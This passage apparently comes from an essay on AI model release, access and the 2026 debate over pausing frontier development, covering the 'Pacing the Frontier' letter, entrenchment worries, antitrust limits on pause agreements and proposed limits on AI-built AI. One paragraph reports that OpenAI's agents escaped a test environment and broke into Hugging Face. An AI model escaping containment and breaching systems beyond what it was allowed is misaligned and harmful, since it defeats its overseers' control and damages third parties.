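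The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on its capabilities. A model that gives good advice on employment law adds almost no danger, so there is little reason to withhold it. A model that finds a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system adds a lot of danger until people have repaired such flaws, and much less afterward. Delaying release until the repairs are made is therefore easier to justify than restricting access permanently.

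Developers could also share the answers without sharing the model, as with the repairs to Linux. A developer could check small firms' code on request and return only the flaws it found. Firms would have to show the developer their code, and attackers might submit other people's programs. But the developer could check who owns the code more easily than it could police everything a customer does with an unrestricted model.

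### Would slowing down protect the leaders?

In summer 2026 this old argument became a dispute about whether developers should slow down. Anthropic wrote in an essay that it expected to slow or pause frontier development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 28 July employees of the leading developers published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI research in case it began to outrun human control, but they didn't call for an immediate pause.

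Critics suspected that the leaders were trying to keep competitors out, though The Next Web, which reported the charge, added that nobody had proved this motive. Former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky said that the signatories ran these companies and "could just stop". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, whose chief scientist had signed, argued that broad access to AI was the safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments.

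Earlier work also gives grounds for this suspicion. *Coopting Disruption* (2024) argues that technology giants routinely ration the resources startups need and seek regulation that makes it harder for startups to compete. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes how lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they mean to regulate, so that safety rules end up protecting those companies from competition. Amodei had also called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation. These controls would slow developers trailing the leaders, whatever the motive behind them, although Anthropic said it had never supported a ban on open-weight models.

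Supporters replied that the danger was real and that no developer could deal with it alone. During the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its frontier development, and by 2 September Anthropic had paused some training too (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The pauses partly answer Sinofsky, since companies that only wanted to hold back competitors wouldn't have paused their own work first. But the pauses were limited, and neither company stopped selling its existing models.

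Whether a slowdown entrenches the leaders depends on what has to stop. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another, and both face a six-month pause. If the rule stops only work beyond the leader's present level, the follower can catch up by the end of the pause. If everyone has to stop where they are, the leader keeps its six-month lead and spends an extra six months as the only seller of the best model. The worst rule for access would stop releases but allow internal use, because customers would get nothing new while the developers' staff kept using models that improved every month.

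Anthropic sees the first possibility as a danger. It warned in its essay that a slowdown that lets "the least cautious actors" catch up could leave everyone less safe. Its safety argument and commercial interest therefore both favour a pause that preserves its lead, and outsiders can't tell from the argument alone which matters more to the company. Safety rules with fixed costs raise a similar doubt, because they favour large companies. If every developer had to spend $50m a year on safety testing, a company with revenue of $50bn would spend 0.1% of it, but a startup with revenue of $100m would spend half. Exempting developers below some level of capability would remove most of that burden.

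Competition law is supposed to prevent concentration, but it also makes it legally risky for AI labs to agree to pause development. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that competitors who agree to stop developing products may be restricting output, which American courts ordinarily condemn without considering any justification. Even if a court considers one, safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competing on price would endanger the public.

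Firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would help make a pause work, but they are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. If each developer instead signed a separate contract with an independent auditor, who decided when to pause, the arrangement would be easier to defend but still risky. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at defined thresholds, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. He opposes a general exemption because companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

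Others have tried to take the decision away from the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants government to hold both the tools and the power to use them, according to Axios. Signatories of a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September called on all frontier developers to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. In his December essay, Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that a 14-day version already applies inside Anthropic.

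A limit on using AI to build better AI is the kind most relevant to unequal access. It would restrain the research that a leading company could use to keep extending its lead, but people could still buy answers about batteries or employment law. The limit would work only if inspectors could examine the company's internal work, and no outsider can yet force a developer to allow that.
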